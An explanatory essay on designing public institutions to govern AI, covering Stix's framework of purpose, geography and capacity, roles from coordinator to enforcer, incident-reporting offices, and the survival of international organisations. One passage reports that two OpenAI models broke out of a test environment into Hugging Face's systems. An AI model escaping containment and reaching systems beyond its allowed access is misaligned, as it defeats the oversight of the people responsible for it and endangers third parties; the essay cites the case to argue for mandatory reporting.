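# Designing an institution to govern AI: purpose, geography and capacity

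## What has to be decided when an AI institution is founded

An AI governance institution is a standing public body, national or international, that governments set up to make, support, check or enforce rules about artificial intelligence (AI). It has staff, a budget and a mandate, which is the legal text that sets out its tasks, powers and limits. Social scientists often use "institution" more widely, for any settled rule or norm that shapes how people act, and the phrase "institutional design" keeps some of this wider meaning. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the phrase to mean building organisations, rules and norms that divide tasks and responsibilities among the actors in a field. Anyone who founds an AI body works on the organisation and its operating rules together.

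Several kinds of AI institution existed by December 2026. National testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run structured tests on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The EU AI Office supervises companies that supply general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) and can fine them, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). At the United Nations, a scientific panel assesses the evidence, while governments and others consult at a Global Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental organisation (a body that states create by treaty and join as members). Its 38 founding members are still setting it up, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for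 the news agency Xinhua.

### Soft rules, hard rules and the bodies that run them

Governments can govern AI through legally binding (hard) rules or non-binding (soft) ones. The standard examples of soft governance are shared ethical principles, such as those of the OECD, and forums that promote common norms. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) counts the Global Partnership on AI, which began with 15 members, among these forums.

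Soft rules can also cover quite technical matters. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which AI companies could give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Participation is voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but in September it had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A company that declines to take part in such a scheme breaks no law, and while the text stays unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether companies follow its terms.

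The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is hard law. It lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A soft rule can have much of its effect once it is written and enough governments or companies have endorsed it. A hard rule also has to be applied case by case, so somebody must decide which companies it covers, obtain their documents, test their claims, hear complaints, and choose a sanction that a court will uphold. The first years of the AI Act show what happens while nobody can yet do this. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the duties of general-purpose model providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI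 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, recalls supervision in that period as very cooperative. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect.

National regulators are responsible for much of the remaining work under the Act, and the gap was wider there. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their required single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高. The law bound companies in all 27 countries, whether or not a regulator was ready to apply it.

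The boundary between soft and hard governance is not always clear. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one accepted way for a company to meet its binding duties, and a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The distinction still matters to a founder because it determines much of what the new body will need. Stix thought the existing forums were well placed to handle soft governance, and expected regulation, standards and certification to create the demand for specialised institutions. She also argued that powers of investigation are mostly worthwhile only once a measure has moved from soft to hard governance.

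### Three components

Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote for the people who would set up these institutions. Her paper appeared in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, when few governments had a specialist AI body. She divided the design of such a body into three components, which she called axes.

An institution's purpose is what it is meant to do. Stix outlines four roles (coordinator, analyser, developer of policy and investigator) and spends most of the paper on them. She expects real institutions to mix them.

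The founders have to decide both who belongs to the institution and whom its rules apply to, and the two groups can differ greatly. Only EU countries take part in running the AI Act, but the Act also covers companies elsewhere that supply AI systems to the European market, or whose systems produce output that organisations in the EU use. International forums often have dozens of member states but place no obligations on companies. According to Stix, the choice also depends on the technology. Self-driving cars cross borders, so the countries they pass through benefit from common test procedures and perhaps from a common institution, but a national body may be enough for a system that one country uses in its own public services.

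Capacity covers what and who makes up the institution. Stix lists computing power, data sets and testing facilities as technical capacity, and in-house staff and outside experts as human capacity. She doubts that outside experts can replace staff, since somebody inside has to know what to ask them. She argues that the institution should own technical equipment because, if it cannot run its own tests, it has to rely on others to tell it what the technology can do, and they can then bend the rules towards their own interests. She thinks AI companies might benefit too, because regulators who understand the technology write fewer hasty rules. Capacity is a current problem in the EU, where the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the power to demand access to frontier models took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

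### Why the first choices weigh so much

Stix argues that founders should take care because early choices make later alternatives hard to reach, an effect called path dependence. She takes the idea from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains present arrangements by the order of earlier decisions. On this view, institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and large international ones have trouble taking up new concerns or dropping their original procedures. The first members of a coordinating body also gain a lasting advantage, since they will probably set its focus and its rules for admitting others.

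Her other argument is that when something unexpected happens, governments tend to use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than making new ones. A body designed for the AI of one period will therefore have to deal with the AI of the next, whether or not it is suited to the job. Accurate forecasts of which rules governments will need would reduce this problem, but experts disagree about how AI will develop, and Stix considers such forecasts difficult or even impossible. She adds that deciding not to found an institution also has lasting effects.

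Stix, writing in 2021, had to rely on studies of older institutions, and one of her own examples complicates the claim. Several governments tried to create commissioners who would speak for future generations, but most of these efforts soon failed. The most likely explanation is that institutions with strong backers resist redirection and those without them disappear, so a founder has to guard against both.

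The AI Act is a more recent test, with mixed results. Within about two years of the Act's entry into force, EU legislators had postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, and had added new prohibitions. Dates and lists of banned practices thus proved fairly easy to amend. The division of labour has changed less, and enforcement against high-risk systems still depends largely on the national regulators, despite their slow start. Two years is a short time from which to judge, but this record fits the idea that founders can correct the content of rules more easily than the structure of the bodies that apply them.

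None of this is an argument for waiting. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN's scientific panel said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss the moment when acting would have helped, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Stix's forecast shows how quickly the chance to shape a design can pass. She used an imaginary European AI Agency as her running example because she thought such a body was likely within ten years, but far enough off for people to influence its structure. The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, 28 months after her paper came out, and gave it a different form. The founding decision, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes the Office part of the Commission's own administration, while most versions of Stix's agency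 stood outside it.

### What Stix leaves out

Stix's framework covers only new institutions founded by governments. It excludes non-governmental organisations and older bodies that take on AI work, though she does not consider them less important. She also does not rank the designs. In her view, the best combination depends on the founder's values and expectations about AI, and on the political and economic climate.

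Stix also leaves out the enforcer, a body that can issue orders, fines or bans. She names the role and gives the European Court of Justice as an example, but puts it beyond the scope of her paper. This omission is more serious now that the AI Office can impose fines. A founder working only from her four roles would have no guidance on whether the people who investigate a company should also decide its punishment, a question she raises in a single sentence.

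Finally, she does not claim that three axes are enough or that she has traced all their interactions, and she leaves the geopolitics of cooperation to others. The clearest gap is funding. She mentions financial independence only in passing, although an institution's capacity depends on its budget, and the source of that budget may affect whom the institution is willing to offend.

### An incident-reporting office

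A government that wants an office to collect reports of AI incidents has to decide what the office is for. Wei and Heim define these incidents as events in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. They studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and found two goals. One is to learn from accidents so that they don't happen again, and the other is to hold whoever caused the harm accountable. Few systems serve both goals, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an office that may fine them.

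If the founder chooses learning as the institution's purpose, the office should probably sit outside the regulator. American aviation is the model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed its voluntary reporting system to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them and can promise anonymity. Pilots and others trusted the system more as a result. Such an office needs no jurisdiction over the people who write to it, so it can accept reports from engineers and users in any country. It needs many reports because knowledge of incidents is scattered. In the longer 2025 version of their article, Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service staff supplied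 7% of all the reports and added detail to another 7% that the FAA already had. The office also needs staff who can protect names, merge duplicate reports and work out causes.

An office meant to hold companies accountable needs a different design. It has to compel companies to report, so it can cover only those within reach of its government's law. According to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. The office needs investigators and lawyers, a legal right to company records, and the technical means to check them. A founder could build both offices, or add a separate investigative board, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks would be useful for finding the root causes of serious AI incidents. Either option costs more and requires someone to make sure that information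 passes between the bodies.

Geography and capacity also constrain purpose. A founder with a dozen staff and no statute has in effect chosen learning as the institution's purpose, even if they publicly promise more. A founder who wants a wide international membership has very likely made the same choice, since few governments would let a foreign office punish their own companies.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A voluntary learning office might have drawn lessons from the break-in afterwards, but it could not have required OpenAI to report it sooner.

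## Deciding whether a new institution is needed

Benifei responded to the Hugging Face break-in by calling on an existing office to use its current powers. Many proposals for governing AI begin with a new agency instead. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted an international AI body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Both men named an institution before anyone had settled what it should do. Nabil points out in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the two would be fundamentally different organisations.

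A founder can avoid this by first listing the functions that somebody has to perform, then finding out who performs each of them now, and then identifying the gap before comparing remedies. The three remedies are to extend an existing body, found a new one, or link several together.

### From functions to a gap

Lists of functions already exist. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts proposals for global AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits, and promoting collective security. These are too broad to draft from, since "setting standards" could mean writing a treaty or a template for test reports. The December 2023 interim report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI comes closer to what a drafter needs, with functions that include monitoring risks,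 reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses.

A search for who already does the work can find a lot. For the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), a working group of more than 40 UN entities matched functions to the UN's own bodies and legal instruments. It concluded that the UN should keep its networked approach and build on what it had. That may be right, but the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO led the group, and a new AI agency could compete with both for money and tasks. Someone whose organisation is not listed in the inventory should therefore check it.

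The inventory also has to record how well each body works. GPD and ECNL (2024), two civil-society organisations, criticised the advisory body for presenting institutions from nuclear and financial governance as examples without assessing how effective they were or how such models would protect human rights.

The gap may exist because nobody has the legal power to do the task, because a body has the power but too few staff, or because several bodies do parts of it and don't share what they learn. Governments may also not want the task done. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, urges reformers to separate that last case from a shortage of capacity. When member states will not authorise action, an organisation often goes on meeting but produces little. Neither a new design nor more money can make members authorise action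 or settle a disagreement among them. More staff and equipment help only where the members want action and the organisation lacks the means.

The slow start of the EU's AI Act shows why it matters to identify the cause of a problem before creating an institution to fix it. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and more staff would help. Some member states have also been slow to act, but a new European agency would make up for their delays only if legislators gave it the national regulators' tasks as well. The governments responsible for the delays would have a say in that decision.

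### Is a purpose-built body quicker and cheaper?

Stix suggests that building a new institution might be quicker, cheaper and more effective than spending time and political goodwill on restructuring an old one. She draws on earlier scholars who thought that adding an institution is sometimes easier than changing or dismantling one.

Most theories of international organisation expect states to adapt existing organisations rather than create new ones, because a new organisation takes considerable resources to negotiate, while members of an old one have already learned its procedures and adjusted their own to fit. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, checked this against the record of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them had ceased to exist. In 61 of those cases (28%), states had replaced the organisation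 with a successor whose membership, mandate or function differed significantly. One possible reason, she suggests, is that a few members can block reform of an old organisation, so the others start a new one without them.

This partly supports Stix, since states do sometimes prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. But the data record an organisation that reformed successfully only as a survivor, so the figures cannot show how often states tried reform first, or whether replacement cost less.

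Two cases that Gray describes suggest that creating a new institution can be faster than adapting an existing one, but that the new body may run out of purpose within about a decade and need refounding. In 1948 the United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) to run the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for post-war Europe, and gave it many tasks that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund or a UN commission might have taken on. American officials assembled it quickly, and it worked well while there was aid to allocate. When the aid wound down in the 1950s, its members kept meeting but achieved less and less, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. The World Bank adapted more slowly. It had lost its first purpose, reconstruction, to the Marshall Plan, and spent the 1950s making a narrow range of loans, mostly for infrastructure and energy. It became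 a broader development institution only under George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968.

Speed also depends on how many governments have to agree. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). The European Commission, by contrast, could set up the AI Office by its own decision. Stix's claim is most plausible for a body that one government can create alone and least plausible for a treaty organisation. The AI Office also shows that a founder can combine the remedies, because it was a new unit with new tasks inside an existing administration.

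### One body or several

At the international level, the choice of remedy is between one central body and many. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Governments have placed most trade rules under the World Trade Organization (WTO) but spread environmental policy over hundreds of agreements. The paper discusses six considerations, with examples from the history of such regimes.

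One argument for a central body is political power. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable authority, which can lead to perverse results. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this.

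A single body should also be more efficient and easier to take part in. Separate organisations each need a secretariat and their own machine-learning experts, who are in short supply, and poorer states and civil-society groups cannot send people to every meeting.

On the other hand, central institutions are slow to build, and once built they are vulnerable to lobbying and hard to adapt. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Such talks tend to take longer when a few states have far more at stake than the rest and when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, does more damage when the regulator is central.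 Scattered bodies can be captured too, since a rich company can send people to more forums than a consumer group can. Central institutions can also struggle to adapt, as the International Labour Organization did in the 1990s when it tried to reform how it made rules and who took part. Founders can reduce this risk by requiring periodic renegotiation or by including sunset clauses, which end a mandate on a set date unless members renew it.

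A new institution also faces a trade-off between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules). The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change wanted the United States to join but expected opposition in the Senate, so they settled for a system of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which a president could accept alone. The United States later left anyway. An AI body would probably face the same trade-off, because the states that lead in AI have resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. Several smaller agreements, such as one on testing autonomous weapons and another on liability for them, might persuade those states to accept at least some of the rules.

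Forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to the organisation most likely to give the desired answer, can help or harm. Rich countries moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left slow talks under a UN weapons convention for another forum, and obtained the treaty that bans the mines. It is equally unclear whether policy coordination requires a central body. Such a body reduces the number of conflicting mandates, but separate arrangements can converge without one, as numerous trade agreements did when they coalesced into the WTO over decades.

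These cases show that each effect can occur. They are weak evidence of how often, because the paper uses them as illustrations and much of the argument for centralisation relies on the WTO. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO's strength may have been American power exercised through an institution. They conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they suggest monitoring existing bodies to see whether their rules conflict, whether they take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps unprompted.

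### Networks, and units inside existing agencies

The Carnegie Endowment expects international AI governance to become a regime complex, a collection of overlapping arrangements with different members and functions and no body in overall charge. Climate policy already works like this, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and networks of cities. A regime complex lets governments work on several problems at once, choose different partners for each, and begin with non-binding agreements where they cannot agree on a treaty. Carnegie thinks that some functions may need new institutions, but that governments will more often have to extend the mandates of existing ones.

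The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, published in July 2026 after the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, argues that AI governance has enough organisations but too few ways for them to cooperate. It proposes a federated network of AI safety, security and trust institutes that would document failures in a common format, exchange test methods, and keep a running record of which institutions can perform which tasks.

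The Atlantic Council's model is the internet, which runs on shared standards without a central authority. Carnegie uses cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. Rival states all gain from using the same internet protocols, but a rule against cyberattacks requires governments to give something up. A network of institutes is therefore a good remedy for incompatible test methods, but a poor one when nobody has the power to stop a dangerous release.

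Nabil would put most of the UN's work on AI inside its existing agencies. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights, and poor countries' access to AI for development, and he thinks each needs its own policies and institutions. A general AI agency would need agreement across all these fields, and governments struggle to agree on even one. In a 2023 UN vote on a non-binding resolution about autonomous weapons, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against and eight, including China, abstained. Nabil would have working groups identify the fields where the UN has an advantage, and would encourage the agencies in those fields to build expertise. He accepts that some problems may eventually require new bodies.

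Nabil's argument works well for harms confined to one sector, but less well for a general-purpose model that a single company supplies to every sector. A health agency and an aviation agency would each have to test the same model or trust somebody else's tests, and neither would be well placed to set conditions on how the company trained it. The UN has since taken a middle course by creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, both much narrower than the agency he opposed.

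The usual objection to all these schemes is that scattered bodies overlap and clash. Carnegie concedes that a regime complex can produce gaps, duplication and incoherence, and that it gives dissatisfied states more room to shop for forums or set up rivals. A 2024 study of 534 organisations, *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, found that those that share tasks and issues with others are more likely to survive. This holds only where the overlapping organisations have members in common, and the link is strongest where the most powerful states dominate. These states probably keep the duplicates alive so they can choose among them. Founders who decide to link existing bodies should therefore put the division of labour in writing, because competition is unlikely to produce one.

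### How long international organisations last

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 218 of the 561 organisations founded (39%) have died. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a second dataset with a similar share, 200 of 534. The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, but that average leaves out all those still running, so it is not the life expectancy of a new one. For a founder who still prefers a new body, a more useful figure is that 47 of the 561, about 8%, died within ten years of their founding.

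Nearly half of the dead organisations had a successor or merged with another body. Most of the rest either dissolved by agreement or faded into inactivity. Large organisations rarely disappear. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 cases since 1815.

Survival varied with an organisation's membership and function. About 28% of organisations with global membership ended, against 41% of regional ones. Successful organisations also attract members, however, so wide membership may partly be a result of survival. Technical and scientific organisations lasted longer than most. The ITU, founded in 1865, was adapting to AI when it co-led the UN's inventory. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor. On this record, an international body for common test methods has better prospects than one for military AI.

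However, an institution that survives may still be ineffective. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies", which still operate but make no real progress towards their goals, and 10% as dead. Gray counted an active organisation as a zombie if its members traded less with each other than would be predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors.

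The measure is crude, and Gray acknowledges that her basic coding misses changes of mission like that of the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little in trade but became an effective peacekeeper. AI governance also has no output as easy to count as trade. Even so, more than a third is a high share, and it suggests that a founder should worry more about a body that survives without achieving anything than about one that closes early.

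Neither study covers national agencies, which one government can open or close alone. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also leaves out bodies created by existing organisations, such as the UN's scientific panel. She cites earlier research that found these offshoots died at a higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which states founded directly, is closer to the cases she counted.

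### Signs that a new body was the wrong remedy

The most common warning sign is that an organisation meets often but produces little. The same pattern can come before a renewal, so Gray advises comparing an organisation's output with its own past output over several periods. A young institution has no past output to compare, so its founders should keep their original list of functions and check which of those functions others now perform better.

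If a new institution produces little because the governments that blocked reform in the old organisation have joined it and block decisions there too, the gap was political from the start, and another redesign will not close it. If companies receive the same request for documents from two offices, or face contradictory rules, the founders added a body where they should have merged or linked existing ones. If members take important issues to another forum, they have probably found the new institution too weak or too hard to control.

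A body may also outlive a temporary task. Only four of the 218 defunct organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted ended because their founding treaty expired, and most founders set no end date. For a short-lived problem, a programme inside an existing body would be easier to close.

An idle institution can still be worth keeping, because it can preserve legal authority, experience and contacts at fairly low cost until governments want to act again. Years after the OEEC had finished its main work, its members used it as a forum to negotiate its conversion into the OECD.

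## Choosing what the institution is for

Once founders have decided that a gap needs a new institution, they have to choose what the institution will do about it. Suppose that AI companies in a region all test their models differently, so nobody can compare the results. A coordinator would bring the testers together to agree on a common method. An analyser would measure how far the results differ and explain why. A policy developer would draft a rule requiring one method, an investigator would check whether companies follow it, and an enforcer would penalise those that don't. All five would work on the same problem, but their staff, powers and relationships with the companies would differ.

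Stix describes the first four roles as links in a chain, with complexity, power and impact increasing from one to the next. Founders decide how to combine the roles when they draft the mandate, but it helps to consider each one separately first because each tends to fail in its own way.

### Coordinators

A coordinator aligns the work of others and has no programme of its own. Its staff arrange meetings, keep track of who is working on what, and look for efforts that duplicate or contradict each other. In AI, a coordinator could help governments turn ethical guidelines into practical steps, or reconcile separate certification schemes, test procedures and definitions of "meaningful human control". Stix's European example is the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data protection agencies. The UN and the ITU also coordinate, among their many other functions.

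The main benefit is a fairly neutral place where members can reach broad agreement, with a secretariat that handles some of their administrative work. Governments probably find this the easiest role to accept, since it takes few decisions away from them.

A coordinator that is neutral among its members may still favour them over non-members. It amplifies the interests they share, and its founders choose the first topics. When members agree on a common position, approaches that don't fit it lose support. Members with more resources can shift that position towards their own approach, or take part in several coordinating bodies at once. Countries outside may then have to live with norms they never discussed.

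Each new member adds to the time the group spends reaching a shared understanding before any work starts, and each new topic spreads the staff more thinly. But *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new international bodies, also reports a warning against small groups, because a forum that leaves out a country as important as China may produce a fractured regime.

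A slow coordinator is most harmful in a crisis. Stix gives the example of COVID-19, when familiar questions about privacy and security in digital tools needed quick answers across borders. If members have to vote before the secretariat can take up a new topic, the answer will come late. Founders can reduce this delay by giving the coordinator a narrow subject and letting its staff add urgent items themselves.

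An institution's subject also affects how much its members will agree on. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. An institution that coordinates test methods therefore has a better chance of getting members to agree than one that coordinates values.

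### Analysers

An analyser gathers evidence and draws conclusions for decision-makers. Its staff might map which governments have which policies, track technical progress, or collect existing knowledge about the risks of AI in one sector. The European Parliament's Think Tank, for example, writes studies and briefings for members of the parliament, some on request and some after an important event. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an analyser that runs its own experiments, such as having AI models attack simulated computer networks.

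An analyser can have a lot of influence without any formal power. When governments have to act quickly on a technology they don't understand well, the people who explain it to them also shape the options. The analyser's influence depends partly on what it produces, since politicians can ignore a list of issues more easily than detailed requirements they have promised to act on. Stix points out that an analyser's political and financial independence matters more when decision-makers are more likely to adopt its work.

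The weakness she stresses is dependence on whoever supplies the data. The risk is small for an analyser that works from public information, but one that needs company records has to trust that the company has handed over complete and accurate ones. This is a serious problem for proposals to copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Bak-Coleman and others, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, note that climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data at all. The UN's scientific panel on AI is likely to have the same difficulty.

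Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) add two objections to the IPCC model in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University. They argue that policy lags behind research, which matters more when the technology moves fast, and that a large panel may take scarce AI experts away from other work.

Whoever commissions an analyser's work can distort the findings through their choice of question, even without meaning to. If a health ministry asks only which AI tools would save hospitals money, it won't learn which ones patients distrust. The risk is greatest when the body that commissions the work also supplies the data. To reduce it, founders can give the analyser the right to choose some of its own questions.

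Designers also have to choose between breadth and expertise. An institution that analyses a single subject, such as computing power, can quickly become an authority on it. A general service can follow its clients' changing needs, but it has to find outside experts for many topics, which takes time. Specialisation seems the better choice for testing frontier models, because few people have the skills. According to Hausenloy and Dennis, only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating models in 2023.

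### Policy developers

A policy developer drafts rules or other measures for others to adopt. If an analyser reports that too few organisations can certify high-risk AI systems, a policy developer proposes which organisations should take on the work and how they can start in time. An analyser might also map how well countries follow a set of principles, while a policy developer would argue which principles matter most.

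The European Commission drafted the AI Act proposal using ethical guidelines it had supported and its studies of risk categories and individual cases. Keeping this work in one institution gave it continuity. Stix would prefer a more independent body that could consider whether a measure is needed as well as whether politicians want it. This body, which she compares to an external circuit breaker, would look for problems that governments have overlooked and propose solutions without waiting to be asked.

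She gives no example of such an independent body. She notes that in Britain and the EU, ministries, agencies and senior officials have traditionally shared the drafting. An independent policy developer is therefore the least tested of her proposals, and its benefits are a reasonable guess.

Stix thinks a policy developer needs a mandate that runs beyond election cycles, so that it can work on problems that will matter after the current government has gone. It also needs a route to adoption. Decision-makers are highly likely to use its proposals, which separates it from a think tank. These requirements conflict to some extent, because a government has less reason to adopt the ideas of a body it cannot direct. The commissioners for future generations had a long-term remit but too little support. One compromise is to oblige the government to answer each proposal publicly within a fixed time,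 which would leave the decision with elected politicians but prevent them from simply ignoring the proposal.

A long horizon also helps because legislation is slow. The AI Act entered into force 40 months after the Commission proposed it, so its drafters were writing for AI systems that did not yet exist. A policy developer for AI needs people who can think through several possible futures, and it needs to give them enough time to do so.

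### Investigators

An investigator checks whether companies or governments follow binding rules. Its staff examine documents, follow up complaints, conduct audits and report their findings. Stix's examples include the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending; the European Ombudsman, who looks into complaints about the EU's administration; and the inspectors general who review American federal agencies. An investigator can also encourage organisations it never investigates to behave well, because they might be audited.

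The institutions in these examples all watch public bodies, but an AI investigator would spend much of its time on private companies. A company can treat its records as trade secrets and fight a request for them in court. The right to see internal documents, the condition that matters most to Stix, is therefore harder to secure than her examples suggest.

The weakest investigator she describes can read only what is public or what the organisation chooses to hand over, while the strongest can demand all documents and data, including those the organisation keeps to itself. An investigator with a broad remit may have to justify each step before taking it, whereas one that checks whether certain companies meet a specific legal test knows more clearly what it may ask for. Founders with limited political support will probably achieve more with strong access on a narrow subject than with weak access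 on a broad one.

The other weakness is cost, which is hard to justify until there are binding rules. Hausenloy and Dennis raise a related objection to an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors need clear standards to check against, and in 2023 experts had not agreed on any for AI. The IAEA also deals with states, while companies build most frontier models.

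Investigators can take a long time to gain their powers. States founded the IAEA in 1957, agreed its first safeguards document in 1961, gave it a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1968 treaty, and strengthened its verification powers only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite this history as a warning to those who want a similar body for AI soon. But the EU's AI Office, which applies the law of a single legal system, had investigative powers less than three years after the Commission created it.

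### Enforcers

Courts, regulators and other public authorities can act as enforcers. The tools that Maas and Villalobos list include bans, licences, export controls and registers of key resources, which for AI could mean advanced chips. An enforcer's staff weigh the evidence, hear the company's defence, choose a measure, defend it on appeal and then check that the company has complied.

An enforcer deters people from breaking the rules by penalising those who do. But it usually acts late, because it needs evidence that a court will accept, and it cannot go beyond the text of the law. It may also do harm if the rules are bad. Howard, one of the critics in the review, argues that central control over access to frontier models would favour companies that are already powerful and criminals prepared to steal a model.

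International enforcement is harder still. Trager and others propose a way around governments' reluctance to let outsiders punish their companies. An international organisation would certify that a country's own regulation meets a common standard. Member states would then put up trade barriers against countries that lack a certificate or use AI from uncertified countries in their supply chains. National governments would do the punishing, while the organisation would only decide which countries qualify. The scheme would work only if countries with large markets took part and were willing to bear the cost of restricting trade.

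Gutierrez suggests a milder tool, modelled on the "red notices" that Interpol circulates to police forces. A technical secretariat would warn governments about a dangerous AI system, and the company behind it could contest the warning before an arbitration board. Nindler would, in extreme cases, use force authorised by the UN Security Council to uphold an AI treaty. Any permanent member of the council could veto the use of force, so this offers little protection against the countries that produce most frontier models.

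### Seven models from international proposals

Stix's roles are one way to divide up the work. Maas and Villalobos found 49 proposals for new international AI institutions in the literature and grouped them by function into seven models, which are a useful check on Stix's roles.

| Model | Main function | Common example | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts agree on | IPCC | Analyser |
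| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring governments closer together and set informal norms | OECD | Coordinator |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules and sometimes write them | International Civil Aviation Organization | Coordinator, policy developer |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous or illegal activity | IAEA | Investigator, enforcer |
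| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of emergencies and limit the damage | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | Pool money and scientists in a shared project | CERN | None |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Supply a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | None |

Four of the models fit the roles fairly well if the enforcer is counted as a role. Emergency teams, laboratories and aid programmes don't fit, because coordinators, analysers, policy developers, investigators and enforcers all inform, make or apply policy, while these three models deliver something else. Stix knew about at least one of these alternatives, since Maas and Villalobos cite her separate proposal for a European AI "megaproject", with a central headquarters and a network of laboratories doing most of the research.

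**Emergency response** includes early warning, help coordinating countermeasures, and contacts that stop governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency, and a 1986 convention governs early notification of nuclear accidents. An analyser could issue similar warnings about AI, and a coordinator could arrange meetings about them, but an emergency body needs people on duty who can act within hours. There have been few proposals for such a body for AI. Maas and Villalobos suspect that an international body might be too slow to contain a dangerous system once it is in use.

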